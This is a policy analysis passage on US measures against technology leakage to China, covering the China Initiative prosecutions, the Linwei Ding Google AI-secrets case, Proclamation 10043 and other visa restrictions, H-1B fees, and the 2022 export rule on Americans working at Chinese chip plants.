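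A defendant has much better protection than a visa applicant, because a prosecutor has to produce evidence and a court can reject it. Tao was acquitted almost five years after his arrest.

### The defence of the programme, and why it ended

The theft the initiative was supposed to stop was real. The Department of Justice's (2021) case list includes the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, for attempted economic espionage. It also includes the cases of a married couple, both hospital researchers, who stole research on children's diseases and sold it in China, and of a scientist who took proprietary information worth more than $1 billion from an American petroleum company. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in a case about technology from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and paid a $60 million fine.

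CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) counts 152 publicly reported incidents. Where the purpose was clear, 48 percent were attempts to get commercial technology and 38 percent military technology. About 45 percent of the people responsible worked for the Chinese military or government. A third of the incidents involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Investigators who looked mainly at scientists of Chinese descent would miss most of these people.

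Supporters also cite the number of investigations. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) quotes the FBI director's 2022 statement that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes an elaborate system of Chinese espionage that includes insider theft and technology transfer under cover of collaboration, but it accepts that the movement of talent is a legitimate part of innovation. The number of investigations is weaker evidence than the convictions, because an investigation may begin with very little evidence, as in Tao's case, which began with a failed attempt at extortion.

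The best evidence of deterrence comes from the summer of 2020, when the FBI interviewed visiting Chinese researchers about links to the People's Liberation Army and prosecutors charged six people with concealing such links to obtain visas. According to the Justice Department, a large number of other researchers with undeclared military ties then left the country. The investigation evidently frightened people away, even though the department dropped a handful of the visa cases in July 2021. No one knows how much useful knowledge those people would have taken home if they had stayed longer.

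Disclosure rules also have a justification unrelated to spying. Allison Lerner, then the inspector general of the National Science Foundation (NSF), told Congress in 2021 that hidden foreign contracts distort decisions about who gets public money. A scientist who has promised full-time work to two universities is probably not delivering it to one of them. But an agency can deal with that without a criminal case, by cancelling a grant or demanding repayment. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million in a civil settlement over allegations about undisclosed Chinese grants to two of its researchers.

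The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. Olsen (2022), the new head of the National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, and gave two main reasons. He said that grouping cases under the name of one country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and that prosecutions over research grants were discouraging scientists, whom the United States needed to attract. He insisted that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, and said that China's government remained a threat unlike any other.

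Olsen promised that Washington would supervise future academic cases more closely. Officials would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality and ask whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old forms could generally expect to avoid prosecution. If prosecutors had applied these tests from the start, they probably would never have charged Hu and might not have charged Chen. But the cases already under way continued. Tao's trial opened the following month, and the department spent two more years defending his conviction.

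### What happened to scientists who were never charged

Fear of investigation can lead people to give up lawful work, which is known as a chilling effect. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them, as Chen does.

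The survey coincided with the height of the controversy, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. The departures Xie and colleagues tracked are harder evidence. According to The Daily Northwestern's summary, almost 1,400 Chinese researchers left the United States in 2020 and more than 1,600 in 2021. But departures had been rising since 2010, and the pandemic and better jobs in China also gave researchers reasons to leave.

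Most Chinese scientists and engineers who had recently earned American doctorates stayed in the United States. Simon cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. For earlier graduates, the share who stayed at least five years was between 85 and 95 percent. People who finished their degrees around the time of the initiative may therefore have been slightly more likely to leave.

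Productivity is a better test of a chilling effect than opinion. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, studied the publications of more than 100,000 life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with Americans who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the gap was larger when papers counted for more if other scientists cited them. The comparison is a good one, because general trouble with international work should have affected both groups. (Pandemic travel bans may have hurt work with China more.)

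That study measured the effect of NIH investigations, which ran alongside the criminal cases and continued after them. According to The Daily Northwestern, about 90 percent of the foreign-interference cases that the NIH raised with universities between 2018 and October 2024 concerned China. The NSF suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others between 2019 and October 2023 after similar inquiries. A scientist can lose a laboratory this way without a trial, as happened to Jane Wu, a professor at Northwestern's medical school. It is therefore difficult to separate the initiative's effect from that of the funding agencies, and I doubt that the affected scientists distinguished much between the two.

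Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied the United States and China in *Building a Wall Around Science*. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent. Scientists in China cited American work less, but their publication rate did not fall. Much of this period came before the initiative, so these are effects of worsening relations in general.

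### Attempts to bring it back

The disclosure rules outlasted the prosecutions. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, led to common forms on which applicants for federal research money must list their foreign ties, so researchers can much less easily claim they did not know what to report. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026), a former White House official for research security, argues that the forms protect the government's money but not ideas. When an agency turns down a scientist because of Chinese ties, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly in China. Donovan would rather classify the small amount of research that is truly sensitive and focus more on private companies, where most sensitive technology originates.

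Some in Congress want to revive the programme. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, but it did not become law. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, also called for a revival. In 2025 a committee report accompanying a spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year called for the Justice Department to re-establish the China Initiative. Thousands of researchers signed a letter of protest that July. The final spending package, which Congress passed in January 2026, appears to omit the instruction.

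Reviving the initiative would change less than either side suggests, because prosecutors still have every charge they had in 2018 and the FBI still investigates academics. In March 2025 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security searched two homes linked to Xiaofeng Wang, a cybersecurity professor at Indiana University, which abruptly fired him and his wife. The main difference would be which cases prosecutors choose. If they again treated an undisclosed tie as a sign of espionage, they would have to contend with the Tenth Circuit's ruling on materiality, at least in the six western and central states where it is binding.

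### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

The most important AI case came after the initiative had ended and involved theft. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the company's supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting them to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. Over about a year he took more than 1,000 files describing Google's own AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together on one model.

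Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China to build computing systems for training AI. He didn't tell Google about either. While he was in China in late 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at an American office to make it seem he was at work. Google discovered his uploads that December, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

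Prosecutors had to prove something different against Ding than against the professors. His undisclosed Chinese jobs were evidence of why he took the files, but the crime was taking them. An engineer with the same nationality and job offer who had copied nothing would not have committed economic espionage. The defence argued that the documents were hardly secret because so many Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but the argument does point to a weakness in Google's security.

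A prosecution like this also comes late. Google noticed the uploads about a year and a half after Ding began making them, and a conviction cannot make anyone forget what they have read. It can stop the thief from building a company on the stolen material, and it may deter other engineers who expect to remain within reach of American courts.

### Whether any of this slowed Chinese AI

No study has measured an effect of the China Initiative on Chinese AI, and any effect was probably too small to detect. None of the four professors worked mainly on AI. University AI researchers publish most of what they learn, so Chinese laboratories could have read the same papers even if the campaign had ended every hidden university tie. The academic cases did not involve the know-how that American companies keep secret, which was a more plausible target.

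The broad trends show no slowdown either. The share of NeurIPS authors working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, nearly the same years as the initiative. It might have risen faster without the prosecutions, though that seems unlikely. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China kept publishing at the same rate, which also suggests no slowdown, but their finding covers science as a whole, and publication counts are weak evidence about the most advanced models.

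The initiative may even have helped Chinese AI by prompting some researchers to leave the United States, though this effect was probably small too. Departures across all fields of science rose by a few hundred people from 2020 to 2021. Only some of those people went to China, and fewer still worked on AI.

The main uncertainty is how much the initiative deterred theft, because nobody can count thefts that did not happen. If fear of prosecution stopped even one engineer from taking a frontier company's training methods to a Chinese competitor, that could have mattered more than all the academic cases together. But the prosecutions most likely to deter such an engineer are those for stealing secrets, and prosecutors could have brought those without charging professors over incomplete forms.

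## US visa and immigration restrictions, 2020 to 2026

Unlike a prosecutor, a consular officer can act on what a researcher might do, by refusing a visa. The United States has used this power heavily since 2020. Some of the restrictions are meant to keep technology from reaching China. Others are part of a broader effort to reduce immigration, and they affect AI companies and university laboratories because so many of their staff are foreign.

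### Proclamation 10043

The main anti-leakage measure is *Proclamation 10043*, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US on the grounds that China uses such people to collect intellectual property for its military. It rests on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival would harm US interests. The proclamation has no expiry date, and the Biden administration continued to enforce it, according to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's site.

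A consular officer who applies the proclamation has to answer four questions.

1. Is the applicant a Chinese national who wants an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors) in order to study or do research above undergraduate level?
2. Does the applicant receive money from a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, or has the applicant ever studied, worked or done research there? The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as China's effort to acquire foreign technologies and build them into its military capabilities.
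3. Is the applicant's field one that would not contribute to that effort? If so, the ban does not apply.
4. Does another exception apply, for instance for the spouse of an American citizen or for someone whose entry is in the national interest?

The second question matters most, and the proclamation gives applicants little help in answering it. It names no universities and leaves the Secretary of State to identify the people covered "in his or her sole discretion". A single past connection is enough, so someone who began a first degree at a covered university at 18 and has had nothing to do with it since graduating is treated the same as someone who works in its missile laboratory.

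Officers seem to decide largely by university. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes a refusal with a handwritten note about the student's attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close ties to the Chinese military. Chinese state media have an interest in publicizing such refusals, but students also told Boston University that officers might be refusing them because of where they had been undergraduates. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing after reports that officers were applying the proclamation very broadly.

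The rule can also affect students partway through a degree. A visa permits entry, so a student who goes home for a visit may need a new one to return. The PIE News, which covers international education, reported that a doctoral student visited her family in China, could not get a visa to come back, and continued her American course remotely. She therefore still received the training that the proclamation was meant to deny her.

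### How many people it stops

CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* used data on applicants' undergraduate universities to estimate how many people the ban would affect. The number depended on how officers interpreted the ban, but was probably in the low to mid thousands a year. Unnamed officials had told reporters to expect 3,000 to 5,000.

The actual figures were at or below the bottom of that range. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by 8 September 2020, according to a spokeswoman's statement quoted by The Express Tribune. In fiscal year 2021, officers refused 1,964 applications under the proclamation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, put this at about 2 percent of the number of visas issued to Chinese students that year.

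The 2 percent figure understates the proclamation's effect on the people it targets, because the denominator includes visas for undergraduates, whom the proclamation exempts, and for graduate students in subjects with no military use. The refusal rate must have been several times higher among applicants for engineering doctorates. The figure also leaves out students who never applied because they saw that their university would disqualify them.

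Later numbers are harder to find. The State Department's table for fiscal 2024 lists 1,102 findings against applicants for temporary visas under all section 212(f) proclamations combined. If that total includes all the refusals under Proclamation 10043, those refusals fell by at least 44 percent from 2021. Officers may have become more lenient, but it is at least as likely that affected students had learned to apply elsewhere.

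### What the proclamation leaves open

The proclamation is poorly suited to protecting AI companies' secrets. It covers only F and J visas, which bring people mainly to universities, where researchers publish most of what they find. It does not cover the H-1B, the visa companies usually use to hire foreign engineers. A Harbin graduate who would be refused entry for a doctorate in computer vision could therefore still come to work at a frontier AI company, if the company obtained a visa and, where necessary, an export licence for the technology involved.

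A visa rule based on institutional ties does have some value against the risk it describes. In 2020 prosecutors charged six visiting researchers with concealing links to the Chinese military, and such a rule would stop some people like them at the consulate, without a trial. But an intelligence service could recruit someone from any university, and it would have good reason to choose a university that visa officers do not look for.

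The State Department also screens visa applicants by field. When an applicant plans to work on a sensitive technology, the officer can hold the case for "administrative processing" while agencies in Washington check the person's background. Law and Border describes a spike in such cases. Since 2018 the department has also limited some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas, so they face checks more often. This screening fits the risk better than a ban based on an old degree, because officers consider what the person is coming to do. Its main drawback is delay. A student cleared in November has missed the start of the course, and a laboratory may give the place to someone else.

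### The 2025 threat to revoke Chinese students' visas

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. The plan sounded like a much broader version of Proclamation 10043. The civil rights group Chinese for Affirmative Action pointed out that the State Department had not defined either category. The Party has around 100 million members, so a loose reading of "connections" could cover almost any Chinese family.

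The announcement came during a general tightening of student visas. According to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*, the administration had terminated records that spring in the federal database that tracks international students. This affected about 1,800 students of many nationalities and put their right to stay at risk. Dozens of lawsuits followed, and a judge reversed the terminations. In the week of Rubio's announcement, the State Department also stopped offering new interview appointments to student applicants worldwide while it prepared stricter screening.

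The mass revocation of Chinese visas does not appear to have happened. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump said that Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade deal with Beijing, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then enrolled. The government did revoke 6,000 student visas by August 2025 and 8,000 by January 2026, according to AAU. Those totals cover all nationalities, and the reasons the department gave in August, overstays and alleged violations of the law, have no particular connection with technology.

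A threat that officials never carry out can still influence people who are choosing where to spend five or six years. A student who applied to American doctoral programmes in late 2025 had seen the government threaten to expel people like them and then, within three months, offer to admit them in record numbers. This gave the United States no protection against leakage and probably deterred some applicants.

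### The $100,000 payment for H-1B workers

The US caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year. Employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations annually, and a lottery decides which registrations can proceed to an application. Universities and some other employers are exempt from the cap. Chinese citizens made up 12 percent of approved H-1B workers in fiscal 2023, second to Indians, according to Simon.

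On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation, also under section 212(f), that barred new H-1B workers from entering unless the employer paid $100,000. Its main stated reason was that companies used the visa to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers. The American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy* notes that Trump also alleged a threat to national security, but the measure does not distinguish between applicants by nationality or occupation.

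Guidance issued a month later limited the payment to new petitions for people outside the United States, so a foreign student who graduated from an American university and took a job in the country was exempt. Employers could ask for a waiver in the national interest, but the guidance described such waivers as "extraordinarily rare", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and required, among other things, that no American be available for the job.

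Three groups of plaintiffs challenged the payment, and the courts disagreed. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, DC, ruled against the US Chamber of Commerce and AAU, upholding the payment as a lawful use of the president's power over entry. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for a coalition of states, finding that the payment was a tax that Congress had not authorised the executive to impose. In July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump nevertheless extended the proclamation in September by a year, to 21 September 2027. Less than two weeks later, a federal judge in California also ruled against the agencies, finding that they had skipped the procedure the law requires for new rules. By late November the Department of Homeland Security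 (DHS) had suspended the payment while the litigation continued.

None of these defeats threatens Proclamation 10043. Sorokin objected to the government charging money for entry, but Proclamation 10043 only denies entry, which section 212(f) plainly allows.

In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process. The fee could matter more to AI companies than the original payment, because it would apply to people already in the country.

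| | $100,000 payment (2025 proclamation) | $103,265 fee (2026 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires an engineer from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company hires a foreign graduate already in the US | Exempt | Pays |
| University hires a researcher from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| Employer extends a current worker's visa | Exempt | Exempt |
| Position in late November 2026 | Suspended | Not yet in force |

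DHS says in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) that the fee would help pay for the wider immigration system. The American Institute of Physics expects lawsuits over this use of the money too, because the law ties such fees to the cost of handling applications and DHS has never read it so broadly before.

Neither charge would do much to stop a leading AI company from hiring the people it most wants. Kraus (2025) notes in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that top researchers have received nine-figure pay packages, next to which $100,000 is trivial. That sum would be a much greater burden for a start-up with ten employees, or for a university bringing in a postdoctoral researcher under the 2025 proclamation. The clearest reported effect was outside the AI industry, in IT outsourcing, where large firms cut their H-1B registrations by 92 percent, according to the Free Press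 Journal.

A change to the H-1B lottery may affect more AI staff than the payment did. DHS has given better odds to workers whose wages are high for their occupation. When this was still a proposal, Kraus pointed out that it compared wages within occupations, so a well-paid event planner could outrank an early-career AI engineer who earned far more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that the new system would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 percent. Some states have added their own limits. In January 2026 the governor of Texas barred the state's public universities from sponsoring H-1B workers without written permission from a state commission.

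### What firms do when they cannot get a visa

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that American multinationals hired more people abroad when they could not get H-1B visas. The cap on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt firms that had relied on the programme and made little difference to others. The study compared the two groups' foreign hiring before and after the cut. It also used later lotteries, in which chance decided how many workers each firm could bring in. Firms added about 0.4 employees at their foreign affiliates for each visa they wanted and could not get, and the most international firms added about 0.9. The increases were largest in Canada, India and China.

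If an American company cannot bring a Chinese engineer to California and hires the same person in Beijing instead, American policy has moved a skilled job to the country it was meant to help the United States compete with. The engineer is also much more likely to work for a Chinese company next.

The effects of a lost visa look less alarming in research on patents. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared firms that won and lost the visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on the number of patents a firm obtained, and the new worker largely replaced someone the firm would otherwise have employed. Because the lotteries were random, this is strong evidence about the firms that entered them.

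But those firms were an unusual group. In both years the lottery covered only petitions that arrived on the day the quota ran out, so it excluded employers that had applied earlier. Many employers of H-1B workers also never patent anything, whoever they hire. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2022) studied start-ups instead in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, and found that those with more luck in the lottery later raised more outside funding and obtained more patents. One missing hire matters more to a start-up with eight engineers than to a consulting firm with thousands of programmers.

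The offshoring and patent results are also compatible, because a company that loses the lottery and hires its engineer in Vancouver can still patent what the engineer invents. Its patent count then shows no loss, although the United States has lost the job, the taxes and whatever the engineer would have taught colleagues nearby. Lottery studies compare one firm with another, so they miss almost all of this lost teaching. Research on the 1920s quotas compared whole fields and found that it accounted for most of the damage. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, compared cities and found that when the cap was higher, inventors with Chinese and Indian names patented more in the cities that depended most on the visa, while patenting by other inventors changed little.

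All of this evidence is about typical H-1B workers, most of whom are competent programmers whom a firm can replace. The few hundred people who build frontier models are not typical, so the start-up result is probably a better guide for them, though no lottery study includes enough AI researchers to test this directly.

### Who stays and who no longer comes

Most Chinese researchers who were already established in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS 2019. In 2025, after the China Initiative, the pandemic, Proclamation 10043 and the rise of well-funded Chinese AI companies, 87 were still at American institutions. This is close to the 83 percent stay rate for recent Chinese doctoral graduates.

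The Economist's finding that more foreign-trained Chinese authors have returned home seems to contradict this, but the two studies counted different people. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked people who already had positions in the United States in 2019, many of whom must since have obtained green cards, taken out mortgages and enrolled their children in American schools. The Economist drew a new sample in 2025 that included people who had only recently finished their degrees, when moving is easiest.

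The change is larger among people who have not yet arrived. The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon. The breakdown by subject for 2024–25 implies a total of about 266,000, a fall of more than a quarter. The largest group that year, nearly 63,000 students, studied mathematics and computer science. The pandemic caused much of the early decline, but numbers did not recover when it ended.

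Evidence for the period since Trump's return to office is still thin. Kraus cites data from the course-search site Studyportals showing that interest in American doctoral programmes was abnormally low in April 2025. A survey of American universities by the Institute of International Education found that the number of new international students fell by 17 percent that autumn, while the total barely changed. Some observers had expected enrolment to collapse, but the total reacts slowly because most of the students in any year arrived earlier. These figures cover students from all countries.

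Another proposed rule would directly affect doctoral students, who can now stay for as long as their degree takes. In 2025, DHS proposed limiting each stay to four years, after which students would have to apply for an extension. Most doctorates take longer. In a survey cited by Kraus, 18 percent of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and remain in the country said they would "definitely" not have come under such a rule, and another 31 percent said "probably". People tend to overstate such reactions in surveys, but even a fraction of that loss would be more people than were refused under Proclamation 10043.

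Visa policy has had its largest effect on the supply of new researchers, while those already in the United States have mostly stayed. Better jobs in China account for part of the fall in new researchers. The damage to American laboratories would be delayed, because a student who chose Tsinghua over Stanford in 2025 would not finish a doctorate until about 2030.

### Recruiting the rival's researchers

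The opposite strategy is to admit as many of China's best researchers as possible, so that they work for the United States instead. The United States used a similar strategy after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1992, Congress set aside up to 750 immigrant visas for Soviet scientists and waived the job-offer requirement, partly to keep weapons experts from selling their skills elsewhere. In 2022, the Biden administration asked Congress for a similar waiver for Russians with advanced degrees in fields that included AI, but Congress did not grant it.

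High stay rates are the best argument for trying to draw talent away from China. If more than four in five Chinese doctoral students stay in the United States, each cohort is a large transfer of talent from China, which has paid for their schooling. Immigrants also founded or co-founded 60 percent of the American firms on Forbes's 2025 list of promising AI start-ups, according to Institute for Progress research that Kraus cites.

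Current American policy does little to recruit foreign AI researchers. The proposed "Gold Card" would offer faster permanent residence for $1 million plus a processing fee, but annual limits by country mean that Chinese and Indian buyers might still wait for years. China has introduced a K visa that lets young science and technology graduates move there without a job offer. In a 2021 survey, 69 percent of AI researchers in the United States said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good research.

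Opponents reply that any recruit could leak secrets. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in the ordinary way, and he stole its chip and data-centre designs. A recruit with no bad intentions may still have parents in China whom officials can threaten. The export rules on foreign persons also stop applying once a recruit becomes a permanent resident, so an American company can show its most sensitive technology, without a licence, to someone who arrived from China a few years earlier.

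Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but argues that companies can deal with this through better security and vetting, and that China is already too close behind to gain much from copying. The security argument is convincing, because only a small part of a company's staff needs access to its most valuable secrets. The second argument is weaker, because when two competitors are nearly level, the leader stays ahead through the few methods its rival lacks, and a single well-placed engineer may know most of them.

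The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. A new doctoral student in a university laboratory knows no company secrets, contributes to American research, and will probably stay in the United States. The risk becomes serious years later, if that person joins a frontier laboratory and then leaves for a Chinese competitor. Refusing visas to students is a very indirect way to prevent this, and it also keeps out those who would have stayed.

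### What happens to a refused applicant's skills

An applicant who is refused a visa continues to do research elsewhere. Whether the refusal weakens China depends on how likely the applicant was to return there after training in the United States, how much the training would have added to their skills, and where they go instead.

A rough calculation shows how these fit together. Let $s$ be the share of admitted applicants who would have stayed in the United States, and $t$ the share of refused applicants who settle in some third country. Count a researcher trained in China as worth 1 to China, and one who returns from America as worth $m$. For simplicity, suppose that everyone who leaves the United States goes back to China, and that nobody who stays passes anything on. Refusing a group of applicants then reduces what China has only if

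$$m > \frac{1 - t}{1 - s}$$

At the general stay rate of 83 percent, and if every refused applicant remained in China, $m$ would have to be about 6, meaning that a returning researcher trained in America would have to be about six times as valuable to China as one trained at home. That is hard to believe of the average doctoral graduate, given that Chinese universities trained most of DeepSeek's team. If half of the refused applicants went to third countries, $m$ would still have to be about 3.

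The result is different for people who were likely to return to China anyway. Scholars funded by the China Scholarship Council, a government body, generally have to return for two years after their studies, and one refused applicant told China Daily that the proclamation was being used against such scholars. If only 20 percent of them would have stayed in the US, $m$ needs to be just 1.25, and refusal could well leave China worse off. The same is true of serving military researchers, who presumably almost all go back. A narrow ban on these groups is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on everyone who attended a certain university, many of whom may want to leave China for good.

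The calculation leaves out the loss to the United States. At an 83 percent stay rate, American laboratories and companies lose 83 long-term researchers for every 100 applicants turned away.

Third countries gain from some of the refusals. The applicant who spoke to China Daily, which calls him Kerry, had turned down other offers for the American programme and said he would otherwise have been studying at Kyoto University. The United States loses less when a researcher goes to Kyoto or Toronto than when one goes to Shenzhen, because allied countries can keep some of the same technology from China. But American officials cannot decide where refused applicants go, and more of these applicants will probably stay in China as its laboratories improve.

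## The 2022 US rule against working for advanced Chinese chip plants

The United States can restrict the work its citizens and permanent residents do anywhere in the world, a power it does not have over refused visa applicants. On 7 October 2022, it used this power against China's chip industry. Under section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, a US person needs a licence to help certain Chinese plants develop or produce advanced chips, even if none of the goods involved are American. The rule's separate effect is very hard to measure because it came in the same package as new limits on selling those plants American chipmaking equipment.

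### A weapons rule applied to chip plants

Americans already needed a licence to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or Chinese military intelligence. The 2022 rule extended the same law to engineers in a commercial industry. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, is therefore not quite right to describe the rule as the first time that export controls on China covered people.

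*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the legal reasoning of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The bureau may regulate what US persons do in connection with certain weapons. Its older controls generally applied only to people who knew that their work contributed to a weapons programme. The bureau argued that civilian and military industry are so mixed in China that an engineer often cannot know this. It therefore used its power to require a licence by notifying the public that an activity "could involve" support for weapons. An American who repairs a machine at an advanced Chinese memory-chip plant needs a licence even if nobody has shown that the plant's chips are used in missiles.

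The bureau's 2023 definition of "advanced" included processors made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or below.

The rule on people applies to work with goods that US export law does not otherwise cover, such as a machine built in the Netherlands, Japan or China with little or no American content. The US government could not easily regulate these machines, so it regulated the Americans who sell or repair them. Other parts of the package dealt with American goods.

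### What an American may still do

At first it was unclear how much the rule prohibited. Section 744.6 defines "support" for weapons programmes to include any "contract, service, or employment" that may assist them, and early press reports described a ban on employing Americans without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security then published a much narrower reading in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), under which the chip provision covers three activities: authorising a delivery to an advanced plant, making the delivery, and servicing equipment there. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* says this guidance would have been useful before the restrictions took effect on 12 October.

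The table applies the bureau's guidance to a US citizen who works for a Chinese company and deals with equipment outside normal US export law.

| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Approving the sale of a Chinese-made etching machine to an advanced plant | Yes |
| Delivering, installing or repairing the machine there | Yes |
| Preparing shipping papers after someone else has approved the sale | No |
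| Giving legal advice on export rules | No |
| Servicing machines that only test or package finished chips | No |
| Repairing a machine in a separate building that makes only older chips | Usually no |

The last row depends on the building because the bureau treats each building as a separate plant. If an advanced line and an older line share a building, the rule covers both. An American may also need a licence for specialised chipmaking equipment if they cannot find out how advanced the plant is.

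It is harder to say whether the rule covers an engineer who runs production without ordering or repairing anything. A commenter asked whether it covered any job that might help advanced chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that its guidance on the three activities was exhaustive for this provision. An American who adjusts a process to reduce defects may therefore need no licence. But the regulations also treat software and technical information as items that a person can deliver, so sending the plant an unpublished process recipe could well require one.

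The rule can apply to senior managers, because a chief executive who never handles a machine may still approve its sale. The bureau said it would consider what the executive knew or should have known, and warned companies against keeping information from executives to avoid the rule. It accepted, however, that Americans could comply by excluding themselves from restricted decisions.

The definition of a US person covers more than citizens and green-card holders. It includes refugees and others with protected status, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California is covered until they leave the country.

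In October 2023 the bureau exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in a list of mostly allied countries, provided that no Chinese company owns a majority of their employer. This rule no longer stops an American employed by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese plant. The same engineer would need a licence to do that work for a Chinese repair company. The exemption changed a broad control on services into something much closer to a restriction on working for Chinese companies.

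The current text, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers advanced plants whose owners are based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A South Korean company's plant in China therefore falls outside the main provision. The bureau normally presumes it will refuse a licence, though an applicant can argue for an exception. In 2022 it expected the central part of the rule to produce only five extra applications a year, which suggests it expected most people to stop the work. Chip controls underwent a major revision in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to this provision among its main points.

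### Withdrawals and a change of passport

Companies reacted within days. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began or prepared to withdraw employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's most advanced memory-chip maker, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Such employees help customers fine-tune their manufacturing. According to press reports that Gordon cites, ASML told its US-based staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers, and the Chinese equipment maker Naura told its American employees to stop research work immediately.

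Some of these companies may have done more than the law required. Naura issued its order before the Bureau of Industry and Security had explained that the rule concerned deliveries and servicing. A year later, the bureau said it regretted that companies might have paused or stopped work it had never restricted. Losing a service team affects a Chinese plant in much the same way whether the law required the withdrawal or the company was being cautious.

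The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 publicly listed Chinese chip companies, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working In China Affected By U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Gordon cites a broader estimate from Nikkei Asia that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* reports that several of the executives had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before returning to China. They could leave their companies, stay out of restricted work, or give up their American status. Industry executives told Pandaily that renouncing citizenship would not be easy, since many of those affected had families and assets in the United States.

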